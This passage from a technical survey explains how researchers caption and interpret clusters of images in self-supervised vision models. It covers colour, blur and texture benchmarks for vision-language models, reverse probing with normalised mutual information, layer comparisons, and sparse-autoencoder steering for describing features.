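These examples show that the system can succeed or fail on appearance, but not how often it does either, because Laina and colleagues picked them from 6,000 clusters to illustrate particular points. Their tests with people used a broader sample, but the scores don't distinguish clusters that share an object from clusters that share a texture or a blur. Measuring the failure rate for clusters based on appearance would require a random sample of such clusters and a way to determine what the images in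 each cluster have in common without relying on the captions.

### The explanation from caption data

Laina and colleagues blame the captioning network's training data, which so rarely describes textures and patterns that the network is unlikely to produce the word "felt". They expect better systems to need knowledge of how objects resemble one another in material, appearance or use.

They did not count the texture words in Conceptual Captions or train a second network on different captions, so the explanation was plausible but untested. One way to test it is to ask a vision-language model about the texture directly. If the model names the texture correctly when asked but omits it from ordinary captions, it has only learned to write about objects. If it fails even when asked, the wording of captions does not fully explain the problem.

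Another way is to change the training captions. Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025) did this for a different purpose in *Relational Visual Similarity*. They collected 532 groups of two to ten images that share a pattern, and had a vision-language model write one caption per group with placeholders instead of object names. People checked the captions, and the researchers then trained a captioning model on them. The model produces captions such as "A {object} stands out against gray background", so the choice of training captions can steer a model away from naming objects. However, most of the patterns concern relations, such as an object changing over time, and the researchers did not test captions for clusters that share a texture or blur.

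### Naming colours

Colour is the easiest property to test in isolation. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed six vision-language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, images filled with a single colour and asked them to name the colour freely. On 111 typical, saturated colours, their answers agreed with human names 83 to 100% of the time. On the full set of 330 colours, which includes pale and intermediate shades, they agreed with two computational models of human colour naming only 64 to 83% of the time.

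In a larger experiment, the researchers collected 100 answers from each model for each of 957 colours. 21 terms accounted for 67.7% of all answers. GLM4.1V used these terms in more than 88% of its answers and called many shades "blue". If a vision model had separated light blue images from dark blue ones, GLM4.1V might describe both clusters with the same word.

Qwen2.5 made finer distinctions, such as "light blue" and "dark blue", but was less consistent. Only two of its colour names had a shade that received the name in all 100 trials, compared with 24 for GLM4.1V. Inconsistent names are a problem for methods that count keywords, because the count for one colour may be split across several terms.

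These conditions are favourable because the images contain no objects, shadows or backgrounds. The results show that the models have learned the common colour words, so, at least in models like these, missing vocabulary can't explain a caption such as "dogs in the grass" for a cluster of white dogs.

### Recognising blur

*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) contains 13,500 images, made by applying 27 kinds of distortion, including blur, noise and colour changes, to 100 clean photographs at five strengths each. A model sees only the altered image and chooses one of four answers, such as "Gaussian blur – Level 3". One wrong answer gives the right distortion at the wrong strength, another gives a wrong distortion at the right strength, and the third gets both wrong.

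The best of 18 models, Qwen3.5 27B, answered 61.9% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 51.6%. The majority vote of three people with experience in imaging was right 65.7% of the time. Of all the distortions, the models did best on Gaussian blur, averaging 67.4%. The people identified it every time, although their sample of 256 images averaged only nine or ten per distortion. GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% across all kinds of blur, 51.4% on changes in brightness and contrast, and 50.0% on changes in colour.

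These scores understate captioning ability in one respect, because the test asks for the strength of a distortion as well as its kind, and a caption only needs to name the kind. A model that always recognised the distortion but guessed its strength would score just 50%, because two of the four answers give the right distortion. The scores overstate captioning ability in another respect, because the answers supply the word "blur", which a captioning model has to come up with itself.

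GPT-5.4 did better on strong distortions, scoring 38.4% at the mildest level and 72.9% at the strongest. Reasoning step by step before answering lowered the scores in four of five comparisons. Mao and colleagues similarly found that chain-of-thought prompts produced worse cluster summaries than a direct request.

The results for satellite images are similar. In *SenseBench* (2026), Qwen3VL-32B scored 0.718 on blur and GPT-5.4 scored 0.710, which makes blur one of the easier distortions. Adding a reference image helped with clouds, missing areas and noise, but much less with blur. Comparison images may therefore be less useful for captioning clusters of blurred photographs than clusters united by other properties.

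### Matching shapes and textures

*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) tests matching instead of naming, because most shapes and textures have no short name. Each test image has four panels, and the model must pick which of the other three shows the same shape or texture as the first. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

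One set of shapes consists of silhouettes of familiar objects, such as cats and chairs, and the other of irregular outlines that a program extracted from photographs. When the rotation, surface texture and background all changed between panels, GPT-4o matched 91% of the object silhouettes but only 79% of the irregular shapes. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 77% and 58%. People were almost always right on both sets.

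The models also had more trouble with flat patterns than with realistic materials. When each panel had a new shape and background, GPT-4o matched 88% of flat textures and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 64%, compared with 98% for people. On materials in realistic 3D scenes, GPT-4o scored 91%, close to the human score of 93%. Small networks that Eppel and colleagues trained only for these tasks were nearly perfect, so the tasks are not too hard for a neural network. Eppel and colleagues attribute the models' errors to how vision-language models are trained. This partly supports Laina and colleagues' explanation, but suggests that the training data affects what a model can recognise as well as what it writes.

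Another experiment tested whether descriptions preserve information about shape. One model described each panel separately, and a second model chose the match from the descriptions alone. With textured and rotated shapes, the second model used GPT-4o's descriptions to choose correctly 88% of the time for object silhouettes and 77% for irregular shapes, two or three points below GPT-4o's scores with the images. Gemini 1.5 Pro's descriptions gave 80% and 68%, higher than its scores with the images. When asked to describe a shape, these models can therefore put most of what they recognise into words.

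However, Eppel and colleagues found that the models often described the same shape differently after it was rotated or given a new texture. The models also gave different shapes the same description, for example because both looked like a house. A system that captions images one by one could therefore describe the circles in a cluster as a plate, a wheel and a cup, and miss that all of them are round.

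Models can also find it hard to spot a simple visual difference. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025), models had to identify what makes one item stand out from the others, such as its colour, orientation or size. GPT-4o was right only 46% of the time. GPT-4o and most of the other models in these tests are now old, so newer ones may well do better.

### Properties that nobody asks about

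Evidence is scarcer for cluster captioning, where nobody knows in advance which property to ask about. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models answered questions from twelve benchmarks about images at seven increasing levels of blur. Many answers stayed the same at every level. Even when blur hid the outlines of objects, the models did not consistently decline to answer or report that the image was unreadable.

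The experiment shows that models can answer questions about a blurred picture normally without mentioning the blur, which fits the idea that they often don't mention blur unless someone asks. But it doesn't show how often they would leave blur out of a caption, because the questions were about other things, and most people would also answer them without commenting on the blur.

The benchmark *CAPability* (2025) tests whether captions are correct and whether they are thorough, with separate categories for object colour, overall style and camera angle. The distinction matters for clusters because a more specific prompt may fix a caption that leaves out the colour, but fixing one that gives the wrong colour requires a model that recognises colours better.

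### Sorting the same images by colour, texture, shape or species

Sorting the same images in several ways allows a more direct comparison between appearance and content. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* reports such experiments with X-Cluster, a system that proposes criteria for sorting a collection and then applies them. For each criterion, much as in IC|TC, a vision-language model describes only that aspect of each image, and a language model turns the descriptions into named groups.

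One test collection contains photographs of fruit, and another contains computer-generated objects. In the table, grouping is the percentage of images placed in the right group, using the pairing of the system's groups with the true ones that gives the highest score. Naming measures how close the group names are in meaning to the true labels, on a scale up to 100. The last column gives the grouping score for k-means run on DINOv2 vectors. K-means was given the correct number of groups and does not produce names.

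| Criterion | True groups | Grouping | Naming | Grouping by k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit: species | 34 | 76.9 | 70.7 | 71.2 |
| Fruit: colour | 15 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 36.7 |
| Objects: colour | 10 | 70.3 | 63.4 | 44.1 |
| Objects: texture | 10 | 65.3 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| Objects: shape | 10 | 58.4 | 38.5 | 87.0 |
| Objects: number | 10 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 52.5 |

As expected, X-Cluster sorted the fruit photographs much better by species than by colour, even though there are more than twice as many species as colours. Among the generated objects, colour had the best grouping score, and shape had the worst scores for both grouping and naming. Texture was easier to sort than to name. The naming score can be too strict, because two names for the same texture may not be very close in meaning.

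K-means on DINOv2's vectors grouped 87.0% of the objects correctly by shape, far more than X-Cluster did from descriptions. A vision model's clusters can therefore follow a property closely even when a language-based system has trouble naming it. When the same vision-language model answered a direct question about each image instead of writing a description first, the naming score rose to 71.3 for shape and from 51.5 to 83.2 for fruit colour, but fell from 42.1 to 26.9 for texture.

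CLIP's image vectors separate the objects by texture fairly well, but they are only weakly connected to the texture names. K-means on these vectors grouped 61.4% of the objects correctly by texture. When CLIP instead received the correct list of texture names and matched each image to the closest name, only 34.1% ended up in the right group. The names helped with colour, raising the score from 48.8% to 77.7%, and with shape, raising it from 56.1% to 71.1%.

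One would expect this if web captions rarely mention textures, so it is some of the best support for Laina and colleagues' explanation. It also means that a system that checks captions with CLIP could reject the correct texture name even after a language model proposes it. However, the evidence comes from a single collection of artificial objects, and textures in photographs may be easier or harder to name.

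X-Cluster can also lose a property before it sorts any images. It did propose colour, texture and shape as criteria for the generated objects. But after collecting its proposals, it uses a language model to merge similar ones and remove irrelevant ones. The version of *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR gives "High resolution" as an example of an irrelevant criterion. Removing it is sensible for sorting holiday pictures, but would removes the criterion needed to explain why a model grouped sharp pictures apart from blurred ones.

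### Newspaper photographs with too much ink

*Viral Images* sorted 1,910 clusters of newspaper photographs using eight labels, all of which describe content. It labeled 1,477 of the clusters "portrait". Another 248, or 13%, matched none of the eight labels well enough and went into "other".

The examples from "other" include badly printed photographs, faces in heavy shadow and pictures with several prominent elements. Badly printed images may be grouped by something other than print quality. In a cluster of bad reprints of one portrait, for example, the images may share the person portrayed, and the poor print may only have prevented CLIP from recognising a portrait. The researchers don't report how many of the 248 clusters were affected by print or shadow.

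Other clusters suggest more clearly that appearance influenced the grouping. The researchers inspected clusters whose pictures were published over unusually long periods, such as one with 45 images from a 21-year period, and found that some combined different portraits. In some clusters the pictures had similar poses or formats, and in others they shared the effects of too much ink. Such clusters are errors for a project that looks for reprints, but they are also evidence that CLIP's vectors reflect print quality as well as the person in the picture.

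The label "portrait" would be correct for every image in a cluster of ink-stained portraits, and it could easily match well enough to keep the cluster out of "other". None of the eight labels could have revealed the problem, so the researchers discovered it from the publication dates and by looking at the pictures.

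## Measuring which properties group the images

Reverse probing measures how well an image's known properties, such as its objects, setting or colours, predict its cluster. It is a more systematic way to find out what the images in a cluster share than looking through them, and it doesn't use captions. Laina and colleagues introduced it in their 2022 follow-up to the founding study.

### Predicting the cluster from the labels

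The method needs many labels for each image. Laina and colleagues kept ImageNet's own labels and added about 1,300 attributes by running existing recognition networks on the photographs.

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 1,000 categories assigned by people |
| Objects | 691 categories from two other collections, such as "person" |
| Scenes | 365 types of place and 102 scene properties |
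| Materials | 23 materials, such as wood and brick, and 91 mostly background categories, such as sky, snow and grass |
| Texture and colour | 47 textures, such as "bubbly" and "striped", and 11 colours |
| Other | presence of text, mood, photographic style |

Each image now has a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes it has. Separately, k-means divides the vectors of the model under study into 1,000 clusters. The researchers trained a linear model to predict an image's cluster from its attributes, then tested it on the 20% of images they had held back. The linear model has a weight for every pairing of an attribute with a cluster, and a cluster's score for an image is the sum of that cluster's weights for the image's attributes. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

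The result is an estimate of the mutual information between clusters and attributes:

I(C; Y) = H(C) − H(C | Y)

H(C) is the entropy of the clusters, or the uncertainty about an image's cluster before anything is known about the image. H(C | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the attributes Y are known. The linear model's average cross-entropy error on the held-back images estimates H(C | Y). A better predictor might leave less uncertainty, so the method tends to underestimate the information.

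With 1,000 equally large clusters, H(C) is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.91. If the linear model's cross-entropy is 2.30, its uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely clusters. The attributes then provide 6.91 − 2.30 = 4.61 nats of information.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) rescales this quantity to run from 0, when the attributes give no information about the cluster, to 1, when they determine it completely. The simplest version divides by H(C), which gives 4.61/6.91, or 0.67, in the example. Other versions divide by an average of the entropies of the two groupings. Laina and colleagues multiply the values by 100.

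### Why the direction of prediction matters

The more common method, linear probing, works in the opposite direction and predicts each attribute from the vector. It shows whether the vector contains information about an attribute, but not whether that attribute affects the clusters.

Suppose a model gives each image a vector of two numbers. The first is 0 for squares and 10 for circles, and the second is 0 for red and 1 for blue. Linear probes can recover both shape and colour from these vectors without error. But squares and circles are ten times as far apart as red and blue, so the best division into two clusters is by shape alone. Reverse probing would show that shape determines the cluster and that colour does not help predict it.

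Reverse probing can also detect combinations of attributes. Laina and colleagues illustrate this with red and blue squares and circles that form four separate clusters. In one version of such an arrangement, the clusters lie at the corners of a larger square:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | red squares | blue circles |
| Bottom | blue squares | red circles |

In the researchers' example, a vertical line separates squares from circles, so a linear probe for shape succeeds. No straight line separates red from blue, and the probe for colour is right only 50% of the time. Every cluster has a single colour, but the probe's result could suggest that the model ignores colour.

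Predicting the cluster from the attributes avoids this problem. Suppose the linear model gives a cluster 5 points for each attribute that matches it. A red square then scores 10 for the cluster of red squares, 5 for red circles, 5 for blue squares and 0 for blue circles. The softmax gives the correct cluster a probability of 98.7%. If the model knew only the shape, two clusters would be equally likely and the NMI would be 0.5 with the simplest normalisation. Adding colour brings the NMI close to 1, so a caption for such a cluster should mention both shape and colour.

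The linear model can't detect every combination of attributes. If one cluster were half red squares and half blue circles, and another were half blue squares and half red circles, both would contain equal shares of each colour and shape. The model adds up weights for single attributes, so it could not tell them apart.

### What ImageNet labels leave unexplained

To find out which kinds of property matter, Laina and colleagues first predicted clusters from ImageNet labels alone and then added one group of attributes at a time. The table shows the NMI with ImageNet labels alone and how much each added group changed it. SwAV, DeepCluster-v2 and OBoW are other self-supervised models.

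| Model | ImageNet labels | Objects | Scenes | Materials | Texture and colour | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.70 | +2.73 | +2.92 | +2.93 | +1.04 | +0.21 |
| MoCo-v2 | 57.39 | +2.43 | +2.09 | +2.03 | +0.43 | −0.24 |
| SwAV | 61.94 | +2.42 | +1.92 | +2.01 | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| SeLa-v2 | 63.29 | +2.23 | +1.69 | +1.69 | +0.03 | −0.45 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 64.29 | +2.17 | +1.54 | +1.70 | +0.12 | −0.35 |
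| OBoW | 64.73 | +2.77 | +1.82 | +2.13 | +0.11 | −0.15 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.69 | +1.51 | +0.32 | +0.21 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

The founding study used MoCo-v1, whose clusters have the weakest connection to ImageNet labels. Adding materials, texture and colour helps explain its clusters more than those of any other model compared. MoCo-v3's clusters follow the labels much more closely, although it was trained without them, and the other attributes add little. Captions that name only objects should therefore miss more of what groups the images in MoCo-v1 than in MoCo-v3.

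Adding texture labels can't remove information, so the negative numbers probably arise because extra inputs can make a trained predictor slightly worse on new images. Differences of a few tenths of a point are therefore hard to interpret.

The gain from materials also comes only partly from appearance, because most of the attributes in that group are background categories such as sky and snow, which describe the setting as much as the look of a surface. It is unclear how much of MoCo-v1's 2.93 points comes from the 23 actual materials.

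Given every attribute, the linear model picked the right one of 1,000 clusters for 34.4% of the images with MoCo-v1, 59.6% with MoCo-v3, and 76.2% with a network of the same design trained on the ImageNet labels. Some errors must come from arbitrary boundaries between similar clusters or from mistakes in the automatic labels. Others may come from properties that aren't on the list, which a caption based on these attributes would also miss.

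### Why a small gain can hide an important texture

The gain from texture depends on what the object labels already predict. Suppose a model divides 400 photographs purely by stripes, putting 100 zebras and 100 tigers in one cluster and 100 horses and 100 lions in the other.

| Labels | Information about the cluster |
|---|---|
| Species | 1 bit |
| Stripes | 1 bit |
| Species and stripes | 1 bit |

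The species label already determines the cluster, so adding stripes to the labels gains no information, even though stripes are the only property the model used. If the photographs showed striped and plain shirts instead, the label "shirt" would give no information about the cluster, and stripes would add one bit. The gain therefore measures only the effect of texture that varies among images with the same label.

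Many ImageNet labels predict texture or colour well. Snow leopards are spotted, for example, and tennis balls are usually yellow-green. In each comparison, Laina and colleagues added texture to object labels, so MoCo-v3's −0.36 suggests only that texture adds little once the ImageNet category is known, not that MoCo-v3 ignores texture.

The attributes overlap with the ImageNet labels. When the researchers used the attributes to predict an image's ImageNet label instead of its cluster, they were right 46.8% of the time. Accuracy fell considerably without the object attributes, many of which name the same things as the labels. The researchers did not report how well texture and colour alone predict the label, so it is unclear how much of the effect of texture and colour the labels could hide.

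The separate gains can also miss effects that need several kinds of attribute at once. For MoCo-v3, they add up to only 1.30 points, but using all the attributes together raised the NMI by 3.76 points, from 67.69 to 71.45. For MoCo-v1, they add up to 9.83 points, more than the joint gain of 8.24, which suggests more overlap between the kinds of attribute.

### Properties that matter in only a few clusters

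The original study found that many low-purity clusters contain blurry or grainy pictures, but the follow-up concludes that image quality has no significant effect on the clustering. Both findings can be true, because an average over all clusters can hide the effect of a property that matters in only a few.

Suppose blurry pictures exactly filled 10 of a model's 1,000 equal clusters, so that 1% of the images were blurry. A perfect blur label would then provide 0.056 units of information, the entropy of a property that 1% of the images have. Dividing this by 6.91, the entropy of the 1,000 clusters, shows that the label would raise the NMI by at most 0.8 points, even though blur would be the most important word in ten captions. Compared with that, the 1.04 points that texture and colour add for MoCo-v1 are not negligible.

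The blur labels in the study may also have been poor. They came from CLIP, which compared each image with sentences such as "a blurry image of low quality" and "a noisy, grainy image". An image received a style label only if its best score was at least 0.5. If the score was a plain cosine similarity, few images would have passed, because CLIP's scores for matching images and texts are usually much lower. The newspaper project used a threshold of 0.24.

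To study individual clusters, Laina and colleagues looked for pairs that the linear model often confused when it had only ImageNet labels. They then added one group of attributes and checked which pairs the model could now tell apart. The weights that differed most between two clusters showed which attributes separated them.

Scene attributes separated flying birds from perched ones and building interiors from exteriors. Texture and colour separated whole fruits from cut ones and peacocks with open tails from those with closed tails. Among the material attributes, "skin" indicated whether hands were in the picture. These word lists are a kind of caption, but unlike captions from a single-image captioning network, they come from directly comparing the model's clusters.

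These measurements can still identify a property that only correlates with the one that groups the images. An open peacock tail differs from a closed one in outline as well as texture, so the texture attributes may have served as a substitute for shape. Similarly, a cut fruit differs from a whole one in colour and shape as well as texture.

Another reason for caution is that linear models trained on ImageNet photographs did worse on ObjectNet, a collection of more varied and difficult photographs. In this test, which did not use ImageNet labels, the share of correctly predicted clusters fell from 40.3% to 12.7% for MoCo-v2 and from 47.6% to 20.6% for SeLa-v2. The recognition networks probably made more mistakes on the new photographs, which could explain the drop. But the share would also fall if some attributes had predicted the clusters only because they usually occurred with the real grouping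 property. Only tests that alter images can separate the two explanations for a given cluster.

### What two models have in common

Reverse probing compares clusters with labels, but clusters can also be compared with each other. In the founding study, Laina and colleagues measured agreement using a version of NMI that corrects for chance. SeLa's and MoCo's clusters agreed more with each other (44.0) than with ImageNet labels (40.7 and 37.3).

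Part of the difference may come from the number of clusters. SeLa and MoCo each had three times as many clusters as ImageNet has labels. If a model split every ImageNet category into three equal clusters without mixing categories, its NMI with the labels would be about 93 rather than 100 (uncorrected for chance and normalized by the average of the two entropies). The advantage of 3.3 to 6.7 points is therefore only modest evidence that the models share regularities that ImageNet's labels don't capture.

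These shared regularities could also concern semantic content rather than appearance. For example, both models might separate pictures with people from pictures without them, a distinction that ImageNet doesn't label. Reverse probing on the clusters where SeLa and MoCo agree with each other but differ from ImageNet's labels could help settle this.

A larger comparison suggests that the properties vision models share are mostly semantic. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, analysed 162 models with 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they computed how similar every pair of photographs was and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. A dimension resembles a cluster with degrees of membership, since each image has a weight of zero or more on it. The researchers then measured how consistently each of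 the 8,100 dimensions reappeared in the other models.

Participants judged whether the images in each of 1,059 of these dimensions shared something semantic, something visual, both or neither. Among the dimensions that reappeared most consistently, they rated 80% as semantic or both, and 4% as neither. Among the least consistent, they rated 78% as neither. The share of purely visual dimensions was about the same at every level of consistency.

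A check without human judgement gave a similar result. The collection has 12 pictures of each kind of object, so the researchers could measure how much a dimension's weights varied between kinds and among pictures of the same kind. For the tenth of dimensions that models shared most, about 78% of the variation was between kinds. For the tenth they shared least, about 71% was among pictures of the same kind, which can differ only in properties such as colour, texture and viewpoint.

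The dimensions specific to one model contributed about as much to its image similarities as the shared ones did. The correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how much it contributed was only 0.08. Much of what determines the distances between images is therefore specific to a model and hard for people to name. A captioning system that always finds a plausible object name would hide this.

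### What each model groups by

Models also differ in how much a picture's background affects its cluster. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024), using photographs from nine broad ImageNet categories. They pasted each object onto a background from another image of the same category or onto a random background, then measured how well the clusters matched the object categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

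| Model | Background from same category | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 71 | 60 |
| MoCo-v3, ResNet-50 | 60 | 48 |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 58 | 40 |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-B | 65 | 44 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 73 | 61 |

Random backgrounds disrupted the clusters of VICReg, another self-supervised method, much more than those of the supervised model. Lowe and colleagues suggest that most self-supervised models mix the object and the background because they are trained to recognise each image separately. DINO with a ViT-B network is an exception, perhaps because it learned to focus on the main object. Captions may therefore need to mention the background for VICReg clusters but not for clusters from this DINO model.

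Which properties group the images also depends on the images themselves. When Lowe and colleagues looked at clusters of photographed house numbers, their impression was that the clusters followed the colour and font of the digits more than the digits themselves, but they did not measure this. They also cite an earlier experiment by Vaze and colleagues (2023), in which self-supervised models clustered images by shape rather than by colour, texture or the number of objects. DINOv2's clusters of computer-generated objects followed shape too.

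These results don't necessarily conflict. The computer-generated objects have clearly different shapes, while the house-number images all show digits in similar frames but vary a lot in colour. A property can divide a collection only if the images differ in it and the model's vectors reflect the difference. Captions for the same model may therefore need to describe shape for one collection and colour for another.

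Training on labels makes the labelled categories count for more in how a model groups images. When Lowe and colleagues trained self-supervised models further on ImageNet labels, agreement with the categories rose by 11.1 points on ordinary photographs, excluding one model that performed poorly without this training. On eight collections unlike ImageNet, including close-ups of textures, satellite images and tumour tissue, agreement fell by 5.8 points. Only one of the eight is about texture, so the fall doesn't directly measure how much texture information the models lost.

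Learning from text seems to have a similar effect. CLIP's vectors depend more on objects and less on colour than DINO's, so object names should fit CLIP clusters better.

### Early and late layers

A network computes an image's representation in steps called layers, and researchers can cluster the output of any layer. In *DualToken*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared layers 6 and 26 of SigLIP, a model that learned from images and texts much as CLIP did. For each layer, they averaged the vectors for all positions in an image and ran k-means with 1,000 clusters on the ImageNet validation images.

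The clusters from layer 6 mostly grouped images by colour and texture. One had window screens and the fine mesh of monitors, another had scaly surfaces, and others were mainly red or mainly blue. Captions such as "window" or "monitor" would be true of many images in the first of these clusters but would not explain why they were grouped together. The clusters from layer 26 grouped images by what they showed.

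Song and colleagues show examples of these clusters but don't score them, so the share of layer 6 clusters that group images by appearance is unknown. Averaging over positions also removes most information about layout, which may make colour and texture more prominent. Reverse probing on both layers would quantify the comparison.

*DualToken* mainly aimed to train one network both to recognise images and to rebuild them from its internal vectors, but it also provides some indirect evidence about layers. When the researchers trained a 24-layer CLIP model to rebuild images from layer 6, it could match 73.2% of ImageNet photographs to the right category name. When they used layer 18, this fell to 65.5%. Rebuilding an image requires exact colours and textures, and early layers seem able to hold these with less harm to recognition.

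A study of an older network found the same trend with human ratings. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared people with VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet labels. The task was to look at three pictures of objects and pick the one least like the others. The researchers had 4.7 million choices from people. They simulated 20 million for VGG-16 by finding the two images whose vectors had the largest dot product and picking the third.

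They then found a small set of dimensions that could predict the choices, with 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16. Two experts rated each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while VGG-16's were mainly visual or mixed. According to the study's 2024 preprint, the visual dimensions were most dominant in VGG-16's early layers and least dominant in the layer just before the output. CLIP and three other networks also had more visual and mixed dimensions than people, though the difference was smaller for CLIP.

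The comparison is weakened by a difference in the images used: people judged one picture of each of 1,854 objects, but the network's choices covered 13 pictures of each. Differences in colour or viewpoint between pictures of the same object could therefore influence the network's dimensions but not the human ones. This may explain part of the gap between people and networks, but not the differences between layers, since the method was the same for each layer.

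Some of VGG-16's dimensions only seemed to match human ones. One looked like a dimension for animals, and many of its highest-weighted images showed them, but it also had high weights for cages and mesh and very low weights for some pictures of animals. Another seemed to stand for string but included other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curved. A caption based on the most typical images would probably be "animals" or "string". Checking for images that have the named property but a low weight, or a high weight without the property, would reveal the error.

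Networks share some low-level dimensions. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from all depths of networks with different designs, and found that the shared ones encoded both simple image statistics and semantic properties. The study of 162 models used only the layer just before the output, which may be one reason its shared dimensions were mostly semantic.

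### How many clusters there are

The number of clusters also affects what captions need to include. With ten clusters, names such as "animals" and "vehicles" might be enough. With more clusters than kinds of object, some clusters must show the same kind, so their captions can differ only in other properties.

Identifying one of 3,000 equal clusters takes log₂ 3,000, or 11.55 bits, but an object label drawn from 1,000 equally common ones provides at most log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. Even a perfect label therefore leaves at least 1.58 bits undetermined, equivalent to choosing among three equally likely clusters. Part of this choice may be arbitrary because of over-fragmentation, but the rest must depend on other properties, such as setting, pose or colour.

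When Laina and colleagues ran k-means on the vectors from SeLa's first version, all the attributes together predicted the right cluster for 41.2% of the images with 1,000 clusters, but only 33.1% with 3,000. The figure was 29.2% for the 3,000 clusters that SeLa itself had formed during training, which the founding study captioned. Laina and colleagues found that SeLa's equal-size rule lowers the quality of its clusters.

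The NMI moved in the opposite direction, rising from 59.9 with 1,000 k-means clusters to 64.7 with 3,000. Smaller clusters preserve more detail about the vectors, so the mutual information rises even though each cluster becomes harder to predict. A higher NMI is therefore evidence of more interpretable clusters only when comparing results with the same number of clusters. The ranking of models changed little once there were at least 1,000 clusters.

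Smaller clusters may not correspond to finer categories, such as breeds instead of dogs. Lowe and colleagues found little sign that they do in 100,000 photographs of 10,000 species of plants and animals. The clusters agreed well with broad biological groups, but they explained at most 10% of the variation in species labels after a correction for chance. The models had trained only on ImageNet, and newer ones may do better. For models like these, a caption that names a species is probably too specific about the kind of animal and may leave out the property that separates the clusters.

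The model, the layer and the number of clusters together determine how much a caption must say about appearance. For 1,000 clusters from MoCo-v3, an object's name is often nearly enough, although the model may be responding to the object's typical texture. For 3,000 clusters from MoCo-v1, as in the founding study, many captions also need the setting, material or colour. For layer 6 of SigLIP, an object's name is often the wrong kind of caption.

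## Changing the image or the representation to test a caption

Attribute measurements can show which properties predict an image's cluster, but not which ones the model used. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change one property, keep the others fixed and observe how the model responds. They can change the image, for example by painting over a zebra's stripes, or change the model's representation directly.

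### Two properties that always occur together

Suppose a collection contains striped zebras and plain sofas, and a model puts all the zebras in one cluster. At least four rules would produce this cluster:

| Picture | Groups by stripes | Groups by zebras | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped zebra | in | in | in | in |
| zebra without stripes | out | in | out | in |
| striped sofa | in | out | out | in |
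| plain sofa | out | out | out | out |

The collection contains only striped zebras and plain sofas, and all four rules agree on both, so no score based on these photographs can distinguish the rules.

To tell whether a model groups images by zebras or by stripes, it is enough to test it on a picture of a zebra with its stripes painted over and a picture of a sofa with stripes added. The model groups by zebras if it places only the zebra in the cluster, and by stripes if it places only the sofa there.

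In practice, painting over the stripes may leave smudges or produce an animal unlike anything in the training images, and the model may respond to these changes rather than to the missing stripes. Researchers therefore need a control, such as repainting an equally large patch of the background.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most intervention studies concern single features, not clusters. A number in a vision model's internal state often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more properties than this state has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these properties.

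Ferrando and colleagues trained one on the middle layer of the vision encoder in Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. The encoder computes a vector z for each of 4,096 positions in an image. The autoencoder converts z into a list of feature strengths f(z) and then rebuilds z from the list:

f(z) = TopK(z·W_enc + b_enc)

rebuilt z = f(z)·W_dec + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. The expression in brackets gives each of the 8,192 features a strength, and TopK keeps the 25 highest and sets the rest to zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the autoencoder rebuilds z as a weighted sum of 25 directions plus a constant. If there were only four features, with strengths of 3.0, 0.2, 2.0 and 0.1, and TopK kept two, the autoencoder would rebuild z as three times the first direction plus twice the third, plus the constant.

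Ferrando and colleagues tried two versions of the usual captioning method, which shows a vision-language model the five images that most activate a feature. One version lays a green heatmap over the active regions, and the other covers all inactive regions.

### Asking a model what it sees in a blank image

Their alternative, called steering, uses no example images. Gemma 3 receives a white picture. While the encoder processes it, a program adds the feature's direction, multiplied by a constant α, to the vector at every position of the chosen layer. The rest of the model runs as usual, with a prompt to describe the element highlighted in the image. Because the picture is blank, any specific description should come from the added feature. Black images and random noise gave similar results.

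A hybrid method combines the two approaches by giving the model the five images and adding the feature's direction while the encoder processes them. This should draw the model's attention to the property the feature represents.

Ferrando and colleagues scored the captions in four ways:

- **Overlap:** A segmentation model marks the regions that the caption describes in strongly activating images. The score is the area where these regions and the feature's active regions overlap, divided by the area that either covers. If the caption's region covers 60 positions, the feature is active in 40, and they share 20, the score is 20/80, or 0.25.
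- **CLIP score:** This is the average cosine similarity between the caption and the active regions of those images.
- **Synthetic activation:** An image generator draws pictures from the caption, and the score is how strongly they activate the feature on average.
- **AUROC:** This is the probability that one of the generated pictures activates the feature more than a random photograph does.

| Method (Gemma 3, middle layer) | Overlap | CLIP score | Synthetic activation | AUROC |
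|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 0.211 | 0.186 | 0.324 | 0.675 |
| Five images, heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.364 | 0.791 |
| Five images, inactive regions covered | 0.211 | 0.190 | 0.330 | 0.723 |
| Hybrid, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.189 | 0.505 | 0.838 |
| Hybrid, inactive regions covered | 0.216 | 0.193 | 0.461 | 0.788 |
| Blank image, random direction | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.008 | 0.439 |

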